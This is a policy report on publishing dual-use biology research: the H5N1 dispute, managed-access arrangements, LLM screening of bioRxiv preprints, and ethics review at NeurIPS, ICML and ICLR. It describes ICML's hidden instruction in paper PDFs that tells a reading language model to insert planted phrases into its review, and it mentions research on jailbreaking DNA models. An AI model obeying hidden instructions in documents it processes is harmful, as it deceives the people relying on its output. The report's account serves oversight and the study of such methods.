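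Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted to publish one of the papers but later wrote to NIH criticising how the board had reached its decision (The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized*). On 20 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and US health secretary Kathleen Sebelius agreed that both papers should appear in full (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). The journals published them that year.

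### Why redaction failed

The board changed its advice partly because what it learned in March made the altered virus look less dangerous and the data more useful. These facts might have changed the vote even if a sharing system had been ready. But without one, the board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from everybody, including people trying to prevent a pandemic. A laboratory that tested poultry for H5N1, for example, could use a list of worrying mutations. A redacted paper would have told its staff that such mutations existed, but not which ones to look for.

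The government had about a hundred days between its request and the board's second meeting, and it had little American policy to build on. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the difficulty to a 1985 Reagan administration directive under which the results of fundamental research were either open or classified, with only export-control law in between. Classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Three years before the directive, a National Academies committee had considered whether open publication of physics research was helping Soviet missile builders. The committee preferred to seek security through openly demonstrated achievement rather than secrecy.

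Someone would also have had to decide who qualified to see the details. The government had in mind people with "appropriate credentials and affiliations", but the laboratories watching for H5N1 were spread across many countries, some of which were on poor terms with the United States. Officials would have had to check applicants they did not know and trust them not to share the details.

Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, one of the board's first members, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and NIH had not followed the original advice. That is a fair description of the outcome, but it leaves out that the editors had accepted redaction in principle, on a condition that the government never met.

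In November 2012 NSABB published guidance on when H5N1 research might need something other than ordinary publication. The board pointed to four features of such work:

- It produces a strain that spreads more easily or causes worse disease, with a risk of substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the results with little extra information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

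A paper need not have all four, and one severe risk could outweigh the absence of the others. The board suggested that authors could change a paper's content, delay it, or limit who received it. But it considered designing a system to limit access outside the scope of its report, which left unsolved the problem that had caused its own advice to fail.

Later disputes ended the same way. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a 2021 article, lists papers on the 1918 virus, H5N1 and H7N1 influenza, and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In each case, the editors and their advisers eventually decided to publish. They usually asked the authors to say more about their safety and security measures, and often ran an editorial explaining why the work was useful. These steps may improve how authors behave and how readers understand the risk, but they leave the sensitive information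 in print.

### How screening works now

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many journals, created a Responsible Publications Committee after the H5N1 dispute. A paper that may count as DURC gets extra reviews, and experts from a range of fields discuss it in depth. Imperiale told the workshop that the society had asked authors to change manuscripts but had so far rejected none over biosafety or biosecurity.

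That record has several possible explanations. Very dangerous papers may be rare, or changes may usually be enough to deal with the risk. Researchers with the most worrying results may also choose another journal or never write them up. A rejection rate of zero is consistent with all of these explanations, and Imperiale did not say how many papers the committee had examined. Still, the zero rate makes it hard to argue that such committees act as censors.

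Preprint servers check papers faster and less thoroughly than journals do. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, a founder of the biology server bioRxiv and the medical server medRxiv, said that both servers screen for potentially dangerous material. More worrying submissions get more review, as at ASM. Sever wanted more resources for the work and a better way to know what to worry about. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a forum post seeking volunteers to help the servers, quotes him as saying that dual-use screening "already happens to an extent" and that his servers are in regular contact with arXiv, the main server for physics and computer science. Such contact could help staff notice an author who tries one server after another.

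Data repositories also screen submissions. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, which stores research data from all disciplines, said its curators check every submission for sensitive or private material. When they decline one, they refer the author to a repository with tighter access controls, which gives the author less reason to post the data on a personal website.

Large publishers tend to reserve broad powers and leave the details to editors. Springer, part of the company that publishes *Nature*, had such a policy in April 2024, titled *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Authors had to disclose whether dual-use regulations applied to their study. Editors could consult outside experts and send a manuscript for a separate peer review of its misuse risk. They would decline a paper if the risk outweighed the benefit, and they could correct, retract or remove one already published. Removal is a weak remedy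 for dangerous information, since readers may already have copies. Editors at *Science*, as described earlier, decide case by case with expert advice.

Between 2017 and 2019, a group of journals piloted a reporting checklist with a free-text box in which authors disclosed any oversight of their work as dual-use research of concern. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticises the checklist because it did not ask how anyone had assessed the risk and because it left the whole burden to authors at the moment of publication. By then, authors have finished the work and want it published, so they are less likely to be candid about its dangers.

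Computational papers fit these procedures badly. Sharma and colleagues argue that journals and bioRxiv have not meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since generative AI arrived. The policies follow official definitions based mostly on named pathogens, so a new protein design or a trained model can fall outside them. Journals also usually require code, which can add to the risk. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory gave the National Academies workshop three questions to ask before releasing a model: whether the research enables a harmful capability, whether someone without specialist knowledge could exploit or improve the model, and whether it could inform or inspire a malicious person.

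On 30 September 2025, WHO brought together major publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher to compare their practices. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, participants described using author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. They defined dual-use research differently and worried about other routes to publication. They concluded that they needed more expertise in new fields and more similar methods of assessment. If two publishers define the risk differently, a paper can fail one publisher's review and pass the other's even when its author hides nothing.

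### How many journals have a policy

The early surveys are now mainly of historical interest. In about 2010, David Resnik and colleagues at a US government institute for environmental health wrote to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 7.7% of these (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts and that 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two different methods of peer review. Journals with no interest in the subject were perhaps the least likely to reply, so the true share with a policy may have been lower.

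The National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017) reported that federally funded researchers had official guidance on managing risky work, while privately funded researchers and journal editors had no established process. According to the 2021 article on pandemic research, most journals still had no written policy.

More recently, Hurst and Bobier found relevant editorial policies at roughly half of leading life sciences journals but only 22% of leading AI journals. Resnik's group sampled journals at random, so comparing the two studies does not precisely measure growth in such policies. The gap between fields is more informative, because a paper on a biological AI model may appear in either kind of journal. Much AI research also goes to conferences, which have their own forms of review.

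Written policies are easy to count, but outsiders can learn little from them about what editors do. ASM has a committee, a procedure and a record of requested changes, while another journal might have only one sentence in its instructions to authors and never have used it. *Environmental Health Perspectives* began assessing papers for dual-use potential in 2009 but did not add a statement to its author instructions until February 2010, so for some months it screened papers without a visible policy.

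### Managed access at *Science*

In October 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins in ways that escaped the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. They also reported that updates to the screening had since improved detection. They wanted other scientists to be able to check these findings without giving everyone the means to exploit them, so *Science* published the paper with an arrangement of the kind that the US government had failed to produce in 2012.

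The preparation took about two years. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-author of the paper, says in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that the group kept the project confidential until protective updates were in wide use. They borrowed this approach from computer security, where researchers often keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. They also consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts on what to publish. Some urged full openness so that others could reproduce the work, and some urged restraint.

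The authors settled on managed access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent body to be based in Geneva (NTI (2024)). The arrangement works as follows:

1. The authors sorted their data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software.
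2. A researcher who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS and states their identity, affiliation and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
4. An approved applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, and then receives the files.

The plan also allows IBBIS to release material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment, modelled on one at Stanford that funds a hundred-year study of AI, to pay for storage and distribution indefinitely. The company believes no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information before.

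This arrangement answers the objection that *Science* and *Nature* raised in 2011, because people who need the details now have a place to request them. The authors could design it before publication, without a public dispute already under way. They didn't need a new law, because they were deciding what to share of their own work and a private body was handling the requests. Foreign scientists may also find an organisation in Geneva easier to accept than a US government office, though its committee still has to judge applicants from countries whose institutions it may know little about.

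The H5N1 papers would have been harder to handle in this way because their most useful content, the list of mutations, was also the dangerous part and was short enough to copy into an email. Wittmann and colleagues could publish their main conclusion and hold back files that most readers did not need. The companies could also fix the weakness this work exposed before anyone announced it, whereas nobody could make people immune to a new flu strain as quickly.

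The arrangement is new, and the main account of it comes from the company that paid for it. That account doesn't give figures for how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused, or how long a decision takes. A small university group would struggle to copy the arrangement, because few laboratories can fund a permanent endowment. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, points out that academics bear the cost of maintaining restricted releases and get little credit for them. If a journal required managed access without paying for it, well-funded laboratories would find it much easier to comply than others.

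### What reaches bioRxiv

No journal committee reviews a preprint before it appears, so preprint servers are a rough guide to what scientists are willing to post. Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 English-language bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched their titles and abstracts for dual-use content.

The researchers first searched the preprints for words from the 2024 US policy on DURC and PEPP and from the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export rules on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. This left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The criteria covered DURC, PEPP and what the researchers called governance, meaning technical detail that an overseer might want to know about. The model scored each paper three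 times, with the categories in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average on any criterion reached 3.

The model flagged 232 of the thousand preprints it scored. Of these, 114 reached the threshold for DURC, 142 for PEPP and 53 for governance, with some papers in more than one group and 13 in all three. The 23.2% share applies only to papers that had already matched a keyword. If the other 1,361 matches were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1% of the original collection.

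A flag means that the title and abstract discuss a sensitive subject in some detail. Sharma and colleagues cite a flagged preprint on how coronaviruses pass from bats to other species. The work has an obvious public health purpose, and they say the flag does not imply that the preprint's authors were negligent. Papers on vaccines and disease surveillance will often meet the same criteria because they have to describe what makes a pathogen dangerous.

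The method has serious limits because the model had no access to the full text, where authors put their procedures, or to the code. It would miss a hazardous supplement if the abstract was cautious, and could wrongly flag a paper that had a dramatic abstract but no usable detail. Human experts did not check the scores on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 a biosecurity specialist would have picked out.

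The scores also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when repeated scores match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before relying on a measure, and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1's values ran from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and fewer than half of the criteria clearly passed 0.67. Even a high alpha would show only that the model's scores were consistent, not that they were correct.

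The choice of model also made a large difference. The keyword-matched preprints averaged 1.16 when scored by GPT-4.1 but 0.19 when scored by a second model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. A server that adopted this kind of screening could therefore send far more or far fewer papers to its human reviewers depending on which model it used. Both averages were well above those of two comparison groups of 500 papers each, one drawn from bioRxiv preprints without a keyword match (0.02) and one from arXiv (0.001). The method can evidently separate pathogen research from unrelated work, which is much easier than separating dangerous pathogen research from ordinary pathogen research.

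These figures also don't measure how well bioRxiv's own screening works, because the sample includes no papers that staff turned away. Some of the flagged papers may have had extra review and passed it. Sharma and colleagues want servers to monitor titles and abstracts automatically and to combine open summaries with controlled access to high-risk methods. Their pipeline looks promising for choosing which papers a person should read, but using it to reject papers would block many just because they name the disease being studied.

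### Review before submission

Participants at the 2025 workshop who disagreed on much else agreed that journals get involved too late in the research process. Imperiale said that most of the people who review papers for risk "don't know, really, what the concerns are", and he wanted researchers to learn to recognise them before starting a project. He admitted that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined NSABB, and thought most biologists had not heard of it either. Biologists who do not know about the treaty are unlikely to raise a security problem with an editor unprompted.

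Late review also encourages authors to shop around until an editor accepts the paper. The first journal's reviewers may have spent weeks assessing the risk, but the second journal may not know about their assessment. A strict journal can therefore lose the paper without preventing its publication. Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* hoped that researchers who had assessed the risks themselves at an early stage would be less inclined to look for a way around review. That may work for authors who had not thought about misuse, but it is less likely to work for those who have weighed the danger and disagree with the reviewers.

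If review happens earlier, someone else must do it, and the participants disagreed about who. Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested that funders could require risk guidance from the researchers they support. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, warned that government funders may lack the motivation or expertise and would turn to research institutions for advice. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, thought researchers understood the risks of their own work better than funders could. Gibson did not want researchers to be responsible for creating and running the system, and Imperiale thought they were often too optimistic about their work to see its dangers.

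Under one proposal, researchers would register a computational project before starting and submit a risk assessment, which an institution or an outside body would check. Funders or journals could then refuse to deal with unregistered projects. Gibson added that researchers could list a registered assessment on their CVs as an academic achievement. Editors would have an assessment written before the researchers had results to defend, and a second journal could see the same assessment as the first. The system would work less well in companies, whose researchers have less reason to publish in journals, and it would add paperwork to thousands of harmless projects. Some participants also wanted international collaboration on any controlled platform, so that its rules would not simply reflect American practice.

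Participants also discussed tiers of restrictions, with the strictest for the riskiest work. Later proposals apply the same idea to training data, using tiers called biosecurity data levels. Sever favoured releasing information in steps, so that scientists could decide at each step how much more to reveal. Imperiale noted that researchers already accept controlled access to data about human patients, and questioned whether complete openness should remain the default in biology now that more people can afford to do dangerous work.

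Brase doubted that tiered access could be enforced. For something like a biological design system, he said, a person either has access or does not, so there may be no partial version to release. Once anybody has a copy, "it's out of your control". The agreements that IBBIS asks users to sign would give it grounds for complaint if someone leaked a file, but no way to get the file back. Screening applicants reduces the number of people who could leak it, but each approval weakens that protection.

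The breakout group that Vinson reported on offered a partial answer, which was to start with limited access and widen it as scientists learn more about the risks. Mac Gabhann observed that information that looks harmless today may become dangerous when later tools make it easier to use. An editor can relax tight limits later but cannot take material back after full release. While the limits are in place, researchers with good reasons to use the material have to apply and wait.

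## What do AI conferences ask of papers on biology?

Biologists publish their main results in journals, but AI researchers compete mostly for places at a few large annual conferences. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Like a journal, each reviews full papers and publishes the ones it accepts, but on a fixed timetable and a very large scale. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Researchers could submit a paper on a new protein model to any of the three, and most of its reviewers would be machine learning specialists. All three have ethics rules broad enough to cover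 dual-use biology, but none has a rule written for it.

### How NeurIPS built its rules

In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. They also set up a separate review for papers that raised ethical concerns. Authors had no public criteria to follow, and researchers who studied the first year asked for more structure. The conference responded with written guidelines, which Samy Bengio, Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) introduced in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*. Authors also had to complete a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society.

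In 2021, NeurIPS made the impact statement optional and focused it on harms, but also gained the power to reject a paper on ethical grounds, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. The conference adopted a Code of Ethics in 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji called it an initial version that would change as the field did.

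Early counts from computational linguistics, a neighbouring field, suggest that most authors don't include a section on ethics when it is optional. Of the 572 long papers accepted at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 90 (15.7%) had a section on ethics or social impact. In 2022, 141 of 604 (23.3%) did. These counts are old, and they come from a search for section headings, which cannot show whether authors wrote anything useful under them.

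### What the code asks for

Two passages in the code apply most directly to dual-use biology. In one, NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Almost no dual-use paper would fall under that ban, because dual-use research by definition has a legitimate purpose. For example, a group trying to improve vaccines may study how a virus escapes antibodies. Its results might help someone make a weapon, but that is not the group's goal.

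The other passage is about releasing models. Those with a high risk of misuse should come with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use", and the code's example is requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. That is much weaker than the check at *Science*, where a committee looks at who the applicant is and what they want the files for, because a dishonest user can easily accept a code of conduct. Authors are free to do more, but the code has no test for deciding which models are high-risk or which safeguards are enough.

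Under the same code, every submission should also come with enough information for others to reproduce the results, which can include source code, data and trained model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developers' permission. Researchers with a risky biological model could therefore find that the two duties conflict, and the code does not rank them.

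Authors have some room to satisfy both. The version of the code in the 2026 handbook adds "descriptions of the code" to what authors can provide, so a careful written account might be enough. Authors can also send their code to reviewers, who must keep it confidential and use it only for the review. But once a paper is accepted, NeurIPS (2026) expects a public link. Authors whose code will not run on its own must explain why, and the handbook gives special hardware and proprietary software as examples of good reasons. Authors could presumably cite biosecurity, but they would have to argue for it without a precedent in the rules.

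Reviewers' scores may add to the pressure to release. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results. An author who withholds a method for good reasons could therefore score lower on clarity, though there are no published figures on how often this happens.

### A virus paper at NeurIPS 2026

Suppose a university group has trained a model on protein sequences from many strains of a respiratory virus. The model predicts which mutations would help the virus evade existing antibodies, and the group hopes vaccine makers will use it to prepare for future strains. The group submits a paper on the model to NeurIPS 2026.

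Authors first fill in the checklist. They should consider possible harms, but they don't have to write a broader impact section, and answering "no" to a checklist question is not usually grounds for rejection. The rules allow them to post the paper as a preprint before review, so the public may read it before any reviewer does. As with journals, the model has already been built by the time reviewers read the paper.

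The paper then goes to its main reviewers and an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers. Reviewers assess quality, clarity, significance and originality, and comment on whether the authors have adequately addressed the work's limitations and implications. They can also flag an ethical concern from a list that includes data privacy, discrimination, environmental impact and human rights. The closest match for a virus model is "Safety and security", which a machine-learning reviewer might well associate with self-driving cars or hacking.

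Under the instructions, reviewers should flag a paper for ethics review only over a concern that would justify rejection if it proved correct. A reviewer with no training in biology and a vague worry about viruses could reasonably decide that the paper doesn't meet that test.

If the problem is obvious, the reviewer should skip the ethics review and go straight to the area chair. One of the handbook's examples of an obvious problem is a paper that doesn't discuss its method's dual-use implications. The area chair can ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to try another conference. A paper with a sensible paragraph on misuse would avoid this problem, even if its authors planned to put the whole model online.

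If a reviewer does tick "Safety and security", the paper goes to volunteer ethics reviewers, who take up to five papers each. In 2026 their main review period ran from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. The ethics reviewers might recommend that the group restrict access to the weights or leave some predictions out of the paper. The group can see these comments and reply to them.

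The programme committee, not the ethics reviewers, decides whether to reject the paper. NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that in rare situations it may reject papers that grossly violate the code. In past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS would therefore most likely accept the virus paper, perhaps with an extra paragraph and some limits on release. It can also investigate after publication and revoke a paper's published status, tell the authors' employers, or pass their names to other conferences. Those penalties could hurt a career but would not recall a released model.

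### How often reviewers raise concerns

NeurIPS published unusually detailed figures on its first few years of ethics review. The figures are several years old and the form has since changed, but they show how the system worked when thousands of reviewers used it.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged for ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track only) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
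| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |

The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). The others come from NeurIPS (2023), which called them preliminary. The 2022 ethics chairs had earlier reported 500 flagged papers for that year, so small differences between years mean little.

In 2023 the most common concern in the main track was discrimination, bias and fairness, which reviewers selected for 122 of the 395 flagged papers. Privacy and security came next with 91, while 76 papers were flagged for inappropriate applications or impact. None of the categories is specific to biology. Reviewers could have flagged a worrying pathogen model under any of several categories, so the totals don't show how many biology papers they flagged.

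The 2023 chairs welcomed the lower overall rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but main-track reviewers also had to name a specific area of concern that year, and some may have dropped flags they couldn't explain. The way a conference asks about ethics seems to affect how many papers reviewers flag. In 2021 NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, gave reviewers a list of ethics questions and asked them to explain each flag briefly. Reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to its ethics committee, according to NAACL (2021). That was nearly three times the NeurIPS rate, although language research uses a lot of data about people, which could explain part of the gap.

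The best test of the flags came from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The expected overlap by chance was less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random. Even so, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13% of the time.

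The ethics specialists disagreed too. Based on the percentages Bengio and colleagues report, one specialist saw a problem and the other did not in about a quarter of papers with two ethics reviews. In roughly another third, neither saw a problem. NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds that year and accepted eight others on condition that their authors made changes, which they all did. Authors replied to about 31% of ethics reviews. With so few rejections, authors had little reason to fear the process, but that does not mean it failed, since the organisers had described it as educational from the start.

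Reviewers often flagged papers unnecessarily. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes 115 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged without choosing a category. The chairs checked them by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged, and in both years organisers searched submissions for terms such as "facial recognition" to find them. NeurIPS could search for the names of dangerous pathogens in the same way. The bioRxiv screening study described earlier suggests that this would return a lot of harmless vaccine research, so someone with the right training would still have to read the results.

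### ICML and ICLR

ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code but gives authors more latitude. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work. They need not deal comprehensively with risks from speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. This limit is sensible for most papers, since the inventor of a faster training algorithm cannot list everything people might do with it.

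That exemption is harder to apply to biological models. The developers of a general protein model could argue that designing a toxin is a speculative use of a tool they built for medicine. The group with the virus model would have a weaker argument, because its model was trained on data from a pathogen and predicts a trait that could make the pathogen more dangerous. ICML lets reviewers decide where to draw the line between such cases.

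ICML's flag categories for 2026 cover bias, inappropriate applications, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance and research integrity. Weapons appear as an example under inappropriate applications, but biology is not mentioned, so a reviewer would get little help from the guidance in spotting a dangerous protein. The guidance on privacy and security is about personal information. ICML gives far more space to the European Union's AI Act and lists its banned practices one by one, from manipulating people to scraping facial images.

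ICLR requires every author to read and acknowledge its code of ethics. In its guidelines for the 2027 conference, ICLR (2026) recommends an ethics statement of up to a page for papers that raise questions under the code. The suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", which would cover a virus model better than anything on ICML's list. The ethics statement is optional, though authors must include a statement on how they used AI tools. The code contains general duties to avoid harm, and ICLR last reviewed it in August 2020, before the current generation of biological models existed.

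After announcing its decisions, ICLR also publishes the reviews and almost every paper it received, including those it rejected. Authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline cannot have it deleted, and the rule has no exception for hazardous material. NeurIPS makes a rejected paper public only if its authors agree. ICLR adopted openness so that anyone could examine its decisions, which is an advantage for ordinary papers, but a dangerous paper would stay online even if ICLR denied it the prestige of acceptance.

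All three conferences draw authors from countries with different laws and have mostly avoided imposing one country's system on the rest. In 2022 NeurIPS chose not to require approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people, because access to such boards varies between countries. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) describes the conference's code as a baseline in a world without global ethical standards. ICML likewise asks authors to follow local law and their own institution's procedures. This makes the rules easier for scientists in rival countries to accept, but two groups with the same virus model could submit to the same conference after very different checks at home.

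The 2023 guidelines mentioned that researchers had used drug-discovery methods to design biochemical weapons, so the organisers were aware of the problem. The organisers also told reviewers that ethics "should guide, not limit scientific discovery and advancement".

### A rule that ICML did enforce

In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because of how some of their authors had reviewed other people's work. ICML lets some reviewers use large language models and forbids others to. Reviewers stated a preference beforehand, and the organisers applied the ban only to people who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they caught the people who broke it:

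1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that a person would not see but a language model could read. It told the model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the finished reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

ICML found 795 offending reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, authors who review in return for having their own papers considered. ICML rejected those papers, even when the co-authors had done nothing wrong.

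Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They also acknowledged that reviewers could easily avoid detection by removing the hidden text or rewriting the model's output. News of the method was public for most of the review period. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and probably came from the most careless users.

These rejections show that a large AI conference can punish hundreds of researchers when it has clear evidence and is willing to act. ICML had advantages that it would lack with a biological hazard. The reviewers had agreed to a rule that they had either broken or not, and the organisers had set up the test that produced the evidence. The breach was also complete once a reviewer submitted the text, so nobody had to predict its consequences or judge the review's quality.

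A reviewer of the virus model would have to estimate what a stranger might do with it. That depends on how accurate the predictions are outside the computer, what the stranger already knows, what laboratory they have, and what other groups have published. A hidden phrase can't settle that, and experts who look at the same material disagree. Microsoft and the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience met this problem before they released early results from the protein-screening project that later appeared in *Science*. According to the National Academies, James Diggans of Twist reported that reviewers' opinions on the risks ranged widely and were related to each reviewer's own perception of risk.

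Conferences could still make part of the problem easier to check by asking authors for facts instead of judgements. ICLR has already done this for AI-written papers. It allows authors to use language models, but said it would reject 2026 submissions whose authors had used them extensively without disclosing it. A conference could similarly ask whether a model's training data included data on viruses that infect humans, and treat a false answer as misconduct. Someone would still have to decide what to do about an honest "yes", but the paper would at least reach a person who could consider it, which the present flags do not guarantee.

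### The 2025 workshop and the case for specialist reviewers

NeurIPS has given biosecurity more attention in its workshops than in its rules. On 6 December 2025 it hosted a one-day workshop on the subject in San Diego. NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), the workshop's website, said that most generative tools lacked built-in safeguards and that the organisers hoped to develop technical defences, tests for risk and a global coalition. The advertised speakers included Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church. The main organisers worked at American universities, and two of the student organisers were at Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China, the United States' main rival in AI.

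*NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists 38 accepted papers, six as talks and 32 as posters. Some proposed defences, such as removing dangerous material from training data, erasing hazardous concepts from a trained model, or putting watermarks in designed DNA. Others offered tests of what AI agents can do in biology. A third group attacked existing safeguards. One of these papers was on "jailbreaking" DNA models, which means getting them to produce what their developers tried to prevent. The workshop's organisers appear to have written that paper and at least two others, which suggests that few people work on the subject.

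The attack papers raise the same problem the workshop was about. Developers need to know that a safeguard fails, but publishing a way to defeat it also helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. Computer-security researchers usually accept this risk because a software company can fix the flaw, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model already in circulation. All the papers are openly available, and recordings of the talks are also online (Turner, 2026, *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*).

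One organiser, Zhang (2025), called the workshop "a reckoning" and described a growing consensus that existing safety methods were insufficient for generative biology. People who attend such a workshop already think the subject matters, so Zhang's account is weak evidence of what other NeurIPS authors think. The conference's 2026 review form, prepared after the workshop, still has no category for biology.

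A workshop is also not guaranteed to return, because NeurIPS chooses its workshops each year from proposals. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) schedules this year's for 11 to 13 December across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Related work also has a venue alongside a computer-security conference. *The First International Workshop on Cyberbiosecurity* (CyberBio 2026) took place in San Francisco in May, beside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Its broader programme included DNA synthesis and automated laboratories.

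Workshop organisers can set stricter terms than the conference that hosts them. The AI for Peace Workshop at ICLR 2026 excluded papers that promote or optimise weapons-related AI, and also defence research that lacked a critical or ethical perspective. The organisers of a biology workshop could similarly refuse papers that present attacks but include no disclosure plan. An author who disliked the terms could still submit to the main conference.

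The simplest improvement for the main conference would be to recruit ethics reviewers who know biosecurity and send them the relevant papers. NeurIPS already accepts volunteers, so these reviewers can sign up now, but matching them to papers is difficult. In 2021 an algorithm assigned papers by reviewers' areas of expertise, which did not include biosecurity. Luccioni and colleagues reported a year later that the categories were too coarse for good matching and that adding more could help. Adding a biosecurity category would take little work and would let NeurIPS count, for the first time, how many such papers it receives.

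Specialists might also need to see material that the authors don't want to publish. Under a recent proposal to NeurIPS about safety claims for advanced AI, approved hosts would examine sensitive code or models in controlled conditions and check whether they supported the paper's claims. Authors who could not allow even a confidential check would have to claim less. The proposal isn't specifically about biology, but it would suit the virus model well, because reviewers could confirm that its predictions were accurate without the weights being made public. NeurIPS would have to find hosts that authors in every country trusted, and a laboratory in Beijing may not want to send an unreleased model to a host in California.

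## What safeguards could a venue require for biological models and data?

The NeurIPS code does not specify which safeguards a risky biological model needs, but a journal or conference could. It could require authors to leave hazardous data out of training, to keep new hazardous data behind access controls, or to assess a model before release and limit who can use it. Some developers already filter their training data or restrict access to their models, but access controls on data are still mostly a proposal.

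### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers can limit what a biological model learns by choosing its training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The team planned to release the model to everyone and did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. Brian Hie, one of the senior researchers, told The New York Times (2026), "We just wanted to be extra careful."

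The team then tested whether the omission had worked. Evo 2 was worse at predicting each next letter in the genomes of viruses on a US government list of dangerous agents than in those of viruses that infect bacteria. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses showed no correlation with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, though it was competitive with leading models on bacterial and human proteins. When the team gave it part of a viral protein and asked for the rest, the results were effectively random.

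*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins also noticeably reduced the performance of ESM3, the model that designed the fluorescent protein, on virus-related tests. These results are good evidence about the models as released, though Evo 2's developers ran their own tests, and two researchers, Jassi Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, co-wrote both papers. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that other people can weaken the safeguard by training a released model further.

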